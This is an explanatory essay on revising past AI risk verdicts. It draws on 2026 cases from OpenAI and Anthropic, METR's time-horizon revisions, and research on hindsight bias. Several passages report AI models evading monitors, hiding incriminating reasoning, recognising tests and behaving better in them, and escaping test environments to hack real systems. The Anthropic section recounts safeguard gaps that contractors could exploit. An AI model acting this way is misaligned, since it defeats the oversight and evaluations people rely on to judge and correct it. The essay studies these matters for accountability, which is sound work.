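# Revising Past AI Risk Judgments When Understanding Improves

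## What AI risk judgments are and what depends on them

An AI risk judgment is a recorded conclusion about how dangerous an AI system is. It can be a test result, a legal category, a rating in a published report, or a long argument that a system is safe enough to release. The companies that build AI systems make many of these judgments themselves, often in the last weeks before a release, and governments and outside researchers make others. All of them work with what they know at the time, and some of their conclusions later turn out to be wrong, usually after other decisions have come to depend on them.

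### The main kinds

An *evaluation* is a test or study of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran one in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce their reports without the model; the estimate for an earlier model was 8.4. Of 16 participants, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model's help. However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

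Whether those numbers are alarming depends on the *threshold*, a stated level of capability, computing power or risk at which extra duties or safeguards begin. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, concerns models that can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed that decision.

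Another of Anthropic's thresholds, for the automation of AI research, is partly numerical. Anthropic treats it as crossed if, among other possibilities, the company observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at double the baseline rate, meaning two ordinary years of progress in one. If the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold in an ordinary year, the doubled rate is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Applying the threshold still requires judgment, because somebody has to decide whether automated research is a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.

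A *classification* places a system in a category with its own rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies software that screens job applicants as "high-risk", which means it requires documentation and human oversight. The category depends mostly on what the system is used for, not on a test of the particular product.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes its version of the definition from a defence standard, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, start from the assumption that a system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. They sketch a case for an imaginary AI model open to anyone with a free account:

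- The objective is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year.
- The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm.
- The evidence includes test results, reports from outsiders who tried to break the safeguards, and forecasts of how much the model might improve.
- The scope sets out the conditions under which all this holds, including a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once the model has outgrown the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

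Because the reasoning is written down, a critic can challenge a particular step. Specialists call a reason to doubt a step a "defeater".

Finally, a *risk report* assesses a company's models together, as of a stated date. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available at the time, rates the danger from each type of threat, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Conclusions can differ between reports. In August 2026 Anthropic downgraded its February verdict, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

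### From test to release

OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 is a good case because the company published the steps as it took them. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, above the "High" level that earlier models had reached. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

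On the evening of August 6, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The finding was still weak, since it depended as much on the tests as on the model, but it was enough for OpenAI to stop that work.

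OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the firmer evidence that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the training data might have included these flaws, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. On September 1, OpenAI declared the threshold met.

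That verdict is probably right, but it goes beyond the tests. The threshold requires success against *many* critical systems, and the published results cover a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. Somebody at OpenAI had to decide that these three were enough to generalize from.

The decision to release Astra required a separate judgment about safeguards. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as automated filters and account monitoring, would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI also tested whether the model would misbehave unprompted, after an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In a simulation of that setting without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6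 Sol targeted off-limits infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released Astra on September 3, four weeks after that first evening. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which announced the release, also reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, and that it sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. Those monitors are among the safeguards the release depended on. OpenAI weighed these findings against Astra's better behavior overall and went ahead. Anyone who re-examines the decision later will need to know that the company had this information and how much weight it gave it.

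Some ratings are precautions rather than findings of fact. For example, when OpenAI rated an earlier model, gpt-5-thinking, as High for biological risk, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. If later tests had shown the model to be harmless, the rating would not obviously have been a mistake.

### Who relies on the verdict

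Developers rely on their own earlier risk judgments when they make new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic misalignment (roughly, the risk that the model acts on harmful aims of its own) as low and referred to its August risk report for the reasons. It also placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold for new biological weapons, partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which had come out three weeks earlier with the same verdict. The August document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), relies on earlier judgments too. One of its numbered claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. An error about an old model could therefore pass through the August report into the verdict on Opus 5.5 without anyone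 making a new mistake.

OpenAI works in a similar way. It published its safety results for a later model as *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This is sensible because companies now release models every few weeks, and redoing the whole analysis each time would mostly waste effort. But it also makes the verdicts less independent than their number suggests, since an error in one can make others wrong too.

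Governments rely on developers' judgments too. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government what the models could do, and at the government's request it limited the initial release to a small group of trusted partners. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A badly chosen company threshold can therefore become a model for legislation.

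Business customers mostly cannot repeat the tests behind a risk rating, and they bear the consequences if it is wrong. Because of Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and warned everyone else that safety checks might interrupt legitimate jobs, including some with no direct connection to security. Customers lost useful work needlessly if that rating was too harsh, while a rating that is too lenient leaves them with products built on a more dangerous model than they were told. Customers also need to check which version was tested, because OpenAI's published attack results describe Astra with special access for defensive security work, which most customers don't get.

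An insurer covering one of those customers has few past claims on which to base its price, so it has good reason to rely on the developer's ratings. If a rating changes partway through a policy, the insurer is left covering a risk that its price did not account for.

Outside researchers use and check these judgments. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report using unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Researchers who see only the public version have less evidence to work with.

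### Why this is harder than for a bridge or a drug

Misjudged risk is an old problem. Engineers have been wrong about the safety of bridges, and regulators have approved drugs that they later had to pull from the market. Several things make the problem worse for AI.

Methods for testing AI risk are new, and some tests soon stop being useful. AISI wrote in 2024 that the field lacked established theory and practice, and that researchers disagreed widely about both the risks and the remedies. More experience hasn't obviously helped. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In December, GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours, though the institute had expected the test to hold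 "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Once a test is completely solved, the score no longer shows how much more the model can do.

Unlike a bridge, an AI model can also behave differently when it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.

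Unlike the compound in a pill, an AI model can become more capable after release, as people give it better tools, better prompts or more time to work. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A safety margin like the one Buhl and colleagues sketch is supposed to cover these improvements, but developers would need to work out how large to make it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin the policy described. Its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind, so it had used observation and rough estimates. It also found that some of its tests had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities, though it thought the resulting risk was low.

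Many risk judgments can depend on the same test, so a flaw in that test can affect all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes results from ExploitBench and from ExploitGym, another hacking test, and OpenAI used both for Astra. OpenAI's worry about contamination is therefore a reason to re-examine other companies' ExploitBench scores.

How much a late correction can achieve depends heavily on who has copies of the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download and keep them, and no one can recall those copies if the risk judgment later changes. The same is true if the weights are stolen. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, a mistake is easier to correct than it would be with a bridge, because the developer can tighten the safeguards or switch the model off overnight.

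### Stable enough to use, open enough to correct

Everyone who relies on risk judgments needs them to be stable. A customer planning a product around a model needs to know that the model's rating won't change next week for no good reason, and an auditor can only check a company against a promise if the promise doesn't keep changing. But when somebody discovers that a test was faulty or a safeguard was turned off, the same people need the judgment to change quickly. Rules that make judgments hard to revise leave known errors in force, but loosening those rules also makes it easier for a company to drop a judgment it finds inconvenient.

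Anthropic's policy shows how quickly the standards behind a risk judgment can change. The company calls it a "living document" and has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The May revision changed the definition of the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, so a statement from February that a model fell below that threshold and the same statement from September rely on different definitions. Anthropic logs these changes, so a careful reader can work out which definition applied at the time, but someone who sees only the two statements would think that nothing had changed.

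## The different ways a past judgment can turn out wrong

Suppose Anthropic had announced in September that a model it cleared in February was now above its threshold for new biological weapons. The February testers might have made a mistake. Or they might have been right then, and the model became more dangerous later because people connected it to better tools. Or the model might have been exactly as dangerous as before, and only the definition of the threshold had changed, in May. Outsiders would see much the same announcement in all three cases, but only a mistake by the testers would give them a reason to doubt Anthropic's other February results.

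### Corrections, updates and redefinitions

A *correction* is a finding that an earlier judgment was wrong about the facts at the time. An *update* is a new judgment made because the system or the world has changed, and the earlier judgment remains right for its time. A *redefinition* is a change in the standard or category used to judge systems.

A new verdict is a correction if the old one was false given the system, the world and the standard as they were on the original date. If the old verdict was true, the new one is an update when the system or the world has changed since then, and a redefinition when the standard has changed. Later evidence about what the model could do on the original date counts in deciding whether the old verdict was true, even if nobody could have known it at the time.

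METR's work on programmers' productivity is a fairly clear example of an updated judgment. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own software. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster. METR called this result a snapshot of early 2025. Half a year later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) announced that more recent models do speed developers up. The earlier result can still be true of the 2025 tools.

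The follow-up study was also flawed, though, because some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to speed up the work. The study therefore lost some of the tasks on which AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than the one it measured. METR now considers the method unreliable. This casts doubt on the 2025 result only if developers were already withholding tasks at that time. A method can work at first and stop working later, so a reviewer needs to find out when a flaw began.

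### METR's revised time horizons

Many revisions are mixtures, and METR's *time horizons* are an example. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR tends to prioritize measurements that will help somebody assess the risks of autonomous AI, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current figures. Errors in the figures can therefore end up in risk judgments.

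To estimate a horizon, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The predicted chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the horizon (the task length at which the chance is one half) and β controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that until March 3, 2026, the fitting code mistakenly penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most short tasks, and a flatter curve that still fits those successes doesn't fall to one half until the tasks are longer. The mistake therefore overstated the strongest models' horizons, and fixing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This revision corrected a mistake in handling the evidence, while the models, the tasks and the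 definition of a horizon all stayed the same. Anthropic's miscounted survey, covered in the next section, was the same kind of mistake.

A larger revision in January is harder to classify. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, and the number that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the figures moved a long way:

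| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new figures are within the old margins of error, but those margins were very wide. GPT-5's ran from 68 to 281 minutes. One exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new figure is just below its old range of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The estimated time for horizons to double, counting from 2023, also dropped from 165 days to 131, because the old models' figures fell and the recent ones' rose.

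GPT-4 was the same model both times, so none of the change is an update. Part of it is correction, since METR removed or changed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, models could easily cheat on them, or the scoring had errors. Another part is redefinition, since METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". Some of the change is also random noise between runs. METR doesn't say in the announcement how much each contributed. One way to find out would be to score the models on the repaired old tasks alone before adding the new ones.

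Re-estimating an old model also requires access to it. METR left out 19 models, some because they were no longer publicly available. If a developer has withdrawn a model, outsiders may never find out whether an old judgment about it was right.

The method is reaching its limits with the strongest models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its analysis of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours, also showed that a better record can produce a shorter horizon. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the horizon.

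### Hazards nobody examined

A judgment can also be wrong when every test worked properly, because none covered the danger. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in six common AI benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter for compliance with the EU's AI Act. Only 31 questions concerned offensive hacking, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. The leading developers have their own tests for some of these hazards, so the gap matters most for a regulator or a small company that relies on public benchmarks.

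An unexamined hazard can make an old judgment false only if the judgment was broad enough to cover it. "This model scored 12% on our hacking test" stays true whatever else the model turns out to do, but "The risk of catastrophe from this model is very low" covers every route to catastrophe, including those nobody examined. Anthropic's safeguard gap, which the next section also discusses, was one such unexamined route.

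Broad verdicts like the second one are hard to support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, concluded that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It added that developers and users often discover unexpected capabilities only after release.

### Tests that fail to draw out ability

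*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do by finding the right prompts, tools and settings. When evaluators do this badly, they are likely to record a model's failure to do a task as an inability to do it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It also cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on some tasks requiring a model to act over many steps, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of the model.

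METR produced newer evidence more or less by accident when it changed its testing software. It ran five models on the same old tasks with both its own system, Vivaria, and Inspect, which AISI developed. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's was 94 and 78. METR found that both models scored significantly higher with Vivaria but could not explain why. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was higher with Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122. On the new set of tasks, each of three models had almost the same horizon with both systems. The effect seems to depend on the combination of model, software and tasks, which makes it hard to correct for afterwards.

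If a model had an ability in February but testers failed to draw it out at the time, a verdict that the model lacked the ability was false. Discovering this leads to a correction, even if the testers used the best methods available.

### Models that recognize tests

Even good elicitation can mislead if the model recognizes the test, and researchers have tried to measure how well models can do this.

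*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

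Their study also found an elicitation failure in earlier research on the same subject. The earlier researchers had asked every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well on GPT-4.1. When Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, scores rose by up to 0.08, so the earlier work probably understated how well some models recognize tests. But asking a model outright gives something like an upper limit, because a model that can identify a test when asked might never consider the question on its own, or might consider it and behave the same way regardless.

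*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for signs that six open-weight models recognized tests, without asking them. The paper found a pattern in each model's internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of the network. Another AI then judged whether 3,000 responses from each model to an honesty test showed any awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed none. Neither figure is very strong evidence by itself, because an AUROC of 0.7 is modest and the judge had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. But the internal pattern was also a poor predictor of which prompts would lead a model to mention the test, with correlations below 0.19. An evaluator who finds no remarks about being tested in a model's output has therefore learned little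 about whether the model recognized the test.

An experiment by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, supports the same conclusion. They trained models to use type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the models' written reasoning until their detector found no mention of testing. The difference in behavior between test-like and realistic tasks was still 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because they trained this habit in deliberately, the result shows that such a gap can persist without any visible sign, but not that ordinary models have one.

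It is less clear how much models' recognition of tests distorts the results of real safety tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites work by AISI and the research company Goodfire in which models that said they recognized a test appeared safer than they were. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) measured how refusal rates change when a sentence about being tested appears in a model's reasoning. In the most closely matched comparison, a sentence about safety testing raised the refusal rate by 3.9 percentage points, and one about capability testing raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.8. The raw refusal rates differ by more, about 8 and 12 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method of comparison. METR says more bluntly that AI systems typically know when they are in a test, can choose to behave better there, "and in fact do so".

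Developers can make the problem worse without meaning to. OLMo 3 is an open model with published snapshots from every stage of training, so researchers can track how often it mentions being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that the rate was about 1% in the first stage, rose in the second, fell sharply in the third, and rose again during the final reinforcement learning stage. Between one release and the next, about three more weeks of that final stage, with the same data, roughly doubled the rate. A test that gave accurate results for one version may therefore give misleading results for the next.

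When evaluators learn that a model probably recognized a test, their earlier verdict loses some or all of its support, though it may still be true. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often commented on being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes narrowing the claim instead. For example, "the model doesn't sabotage its users' code" might become "the model didn't sabotage code in tests it could recognize". The narrower claim is much less useful to somebody deciding whether to release the model, and finding out whether the broader claim was false requires a better test.

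### False, or unjustified at the time

A past judgment can be wrong because it was false or because the people who made it lacked good reasons, and either can happen without the other. Evaluators who used the best methods of their day but missed a dangerous ability made a justified but false judgment. Careless evaluators can be right by luck. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR criticized the reasons for the conclusion, which could still have been true.

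A false verdict is a problem for everyone who relied on it, however careful the evaluators were. When evaluators reach a verdict without adequate justification, there is reason to recheck their other work, even if that verdict was correct.

A reviewer should use everything anyone has learned since a verdict to decide whether it was true, but has to set that knowledge aside to decide whether it was justified. People seem to be bad at ignoring later knowledge.

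The classic evidence of hindsight bias is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper. In the first experiment, Israeli students read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group didn't know how the event had ended. Four other groups each heard that a different outcome had occurred, so most of them received false information. Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had heard that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, across several events, hearing that an outcome had occurred raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

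In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, he asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, and the average error was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who had heard of a British victory gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after their defeats, and believed they would have seen its importance without knowing the outcome.

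Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, and two failures, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025. The successful replication had 890 participants and repeated the second experiment, which is the closest to a reviewer's situation. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

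Anyone judging an old AI assessment should still take a few precautions, since they take little effort. It is better to give the original evidence to experts who don't know how things turned out, and ask what they would have concluded, than to tell reviewers to ignore the outcome, which is roughly what the students in the second experiment tried to do. Finding such experts is difficult when the failure was in the news, but the approach might work for less famous models, especially if the reviewers also get files on verdicts that held up.

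Reviewers should also work from dated documents rather than the evaluators' memories. Fischhoff describes another study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they tried to recall their predictions weeks or months later, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Hindsight can also make evaluators look better. The students judged whichever outcome they had heard about to be more likely. "Nothing went wrong" is also an outcome, so a weak argument that a model was safe will probably look stronger after a year without incidents.

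### Hard cases

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the case of a system that evaluators assess under restricted access, but which poses different risks once it is connected to more powerful tools. Suppose testers clear a model in January, and in June a tool makes it dangerous. If the tool is new and the January verdict was about what the model could do at the time, that verdict was true and the June verdict is an update. If the tool already existed in January and the testers didn't try it, the June verdict is probably a correction, because the model already had the dangerous ability.

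If the January verdict included a forecast, such as the margin for future gains in Buhl and colleagues' safety case, and the gains exceed that margin by June, the forecast was wrong. Revising the verdict is then a correction, even though the tool was new. So the reviewer has to know what period and conditions the verdict was meant to cover. If the verdict is only that the model is "safe", the company can later call almost any change an update.

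Probability estimates are also hard to prove wrong. Suppose a safety case gives the chance of a model causing a catastrophe as below one in ten million per year, and then the model causes one. The estimate could still have been right, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Fischhoff makes the same point about nuclear war in the 1960s. Nobody can disprove an estimate that the chance was 7%, because the absence of a war rules out only an estimate of 100%. With hundreds of forecasts of 10%, a reviewer could check whether about a tenth came true, but no one can do that for one in ten million. In practice, the reviewer can only ask whether the evidence supported the number, and must do so knowing about the catastrophe, when hindsight is most likely to interfere.

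Finally, a judgment can be right for bad reasons. Some of METR's original tasks had faulty scoring or were easy to cheat on, but most of the re-estimated horizons stayed within the old margins of error. By the test above, most of the old estimates don't need correcting when read as ranges. The faulty tasks still need correcting, and anyone who reused them should be told, because an error that made little difference among 170 tasks could determine the result of a test with only ten.

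## How Anthropic's published risk verdicts were corrected in 2026

Anthropic published risk reports in February 2026 and on August 14, 2026, and the second changed three verdicts from the first. One change is a correction and another is an update. The third is still in dispute because outside evaluators think the August verdict may have been wrong.

The February report centered on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then Anthropic's most capable model. The August report covered the period up to July 15, by which time the company had Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. Three ratings moved:

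| Threat | February rating | August verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | The risk in February was low |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (called "sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, and the early-warning threshold not met |

In the February summary, Anthropic gave its ratings in words, without probabilities, so readers can see whether each rating went up or down, but not by how much.

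### Eleven months without biological filters

The first threat is that individuals or small groups with few resources use an AI model to obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic defends its stronger models against this mainly with *classifiers*, automated filters that read conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. In February, Anthropic listed these filters among Opus 4.6's safeguards, along with manual vetting of any users it had exempted from them.

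AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, and they use the ratings in training. Anthropic first deployed models with the biological classifiers in May 2025, but Constantin reported that the classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges with the models. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

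The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer ever received a record of this traffic. Anyone looking for misuse afterwards had to go back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Anthropic conceded that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the low-resource attackers in this threat model. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have gotten a job at a vendor, for example in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. So about 50,000 people were effectively exempt from the filters without the vetting that the February report had described for exempted users.

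To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of this, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. None showed clear misuse, though a handful were potentially "dual-use", meaning the information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

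This is decent evidence that nobody used the platforms in an obvious way to work on a weapon, but weaker evidence about a careful attacker. The whole search depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognizes dangerous material, including when somebody splits a project into innocent-looking questions. The treatment of the red-teaming transcripts is also a bit awkward, because by Anthropic's own account a red-teaming job was a likely way in for an attacker, whose transcripts would have looked like everyone else's red-teaming. A random sample of 30 from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts has only about an 8% chance of including any particular one.

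Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it still lowered its confidence. It now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and that the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic raised the rating even though it found no misuse. The February rating relied on safeguards that the company believed were running everywhere that mattered. In fact, they had been off for a very large amount of traffic, and nobody had noticed for most of a year. Anthropic therefore had reason to be less confident in its other beliefs about its safeguards.

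The change counts as a correction because the gap already existed in February. The old verdict could lose its support without any change to Opus 4.6, and Anthropic re-rated the risk as it stood in February rather than only issuing a new rating for July. The risk may in fact have been very low in February, with Anthropic merely lacking good grounds for saying so. Counting cases of misuse can't settle this, because no catastrophe would be expected under either rating.

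Constantin describes a second failure involving contractors, which Anthropic learned about from an outside tip in April 2026. A few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that gives software direct access to a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the intruders took no model weights and reached no customer data. The weakness was of the same kind as in the first failure and in the same part of the company, which makes Anthropic's worry about similar unknown issues seem reasonable.

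### A higher rating for misalignment

Most press coverage of the August report led with the second change, in which Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings. This is roughly the risk that a model with wide access inside an important organization causes serious damage on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging safety research, planting back doors in code, or copying itself out of the company's control.

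Anthropic supported its low risk rating with eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations would very probably have been discovered, and that the company would likely catch most attempts at catastrophic harm. Anthropic thinks these arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose "low" because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

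Several of those incidents involved models getting out of their tests, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic has argued that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz responds by citing an evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI led it to do a large retrospective review.

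The change from "very low" for Opus 4.6 in February to "low" for Mythos 5 and Model 2 in July is an update rather than a correction. The ratings cover different models at different dates, so both can be true, and Anthropic has not announced any finding that the February verdict on misalignment was wrong. The rating also rose because incidents that became known between the two reports increased uncertainty, whereas the filter gap involved a specific false assumption in the original.

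The definition also changed slightly. In February, Anthropic counted "innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the ways a model could cause this kind of harm. According to Mowshowitz, the August version explicitly excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, which he thinks leaves out much of what went wrong at OpenAI. Narrowing the definition should, if anything, lower the rating, so it can't explain the increase.

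The classification could still change. If the retrospective reviews show that models were already escaping their tests unnoticed before February, the February verdict had the same kind of gap as the verdict on biological weapons. Checking this would require the dates of the incidents.

Mowshowitz also has a more technical objection. One of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as an attacker poisoning the training data, is "low". He argues that the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so "low" was the lowest rating the argument could support, even without extra uncertainty. This seems right if that claim uses the same scale as the overall rating and covers part of the same total risk. In that case, Anthropic reached the right rating but was wrong that its arguments still supported "very low".

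### The verdict on automated research

The third threat is that AI systems take over so much research and development that progress speeds up sharply, particularly in AI. That could upset the balance of power between countries, or leave people too little time to notice and fix problems in new models. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as very low because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate the work. Much of its evidence came from a survey of how people were using the model.

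METR reviewed this argument in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR said the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. In its productivity trial, for example, programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The summary in Anthropic's report also wrongly counted one respondent's blank answer as a "no".

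The miscounted answer is the easiest of these errors to explain and probably the least important. More seriously, the argument considered only full automation. METR pointed out that AI could also add to the danger by greatly speeding up research while people still did part of the work.

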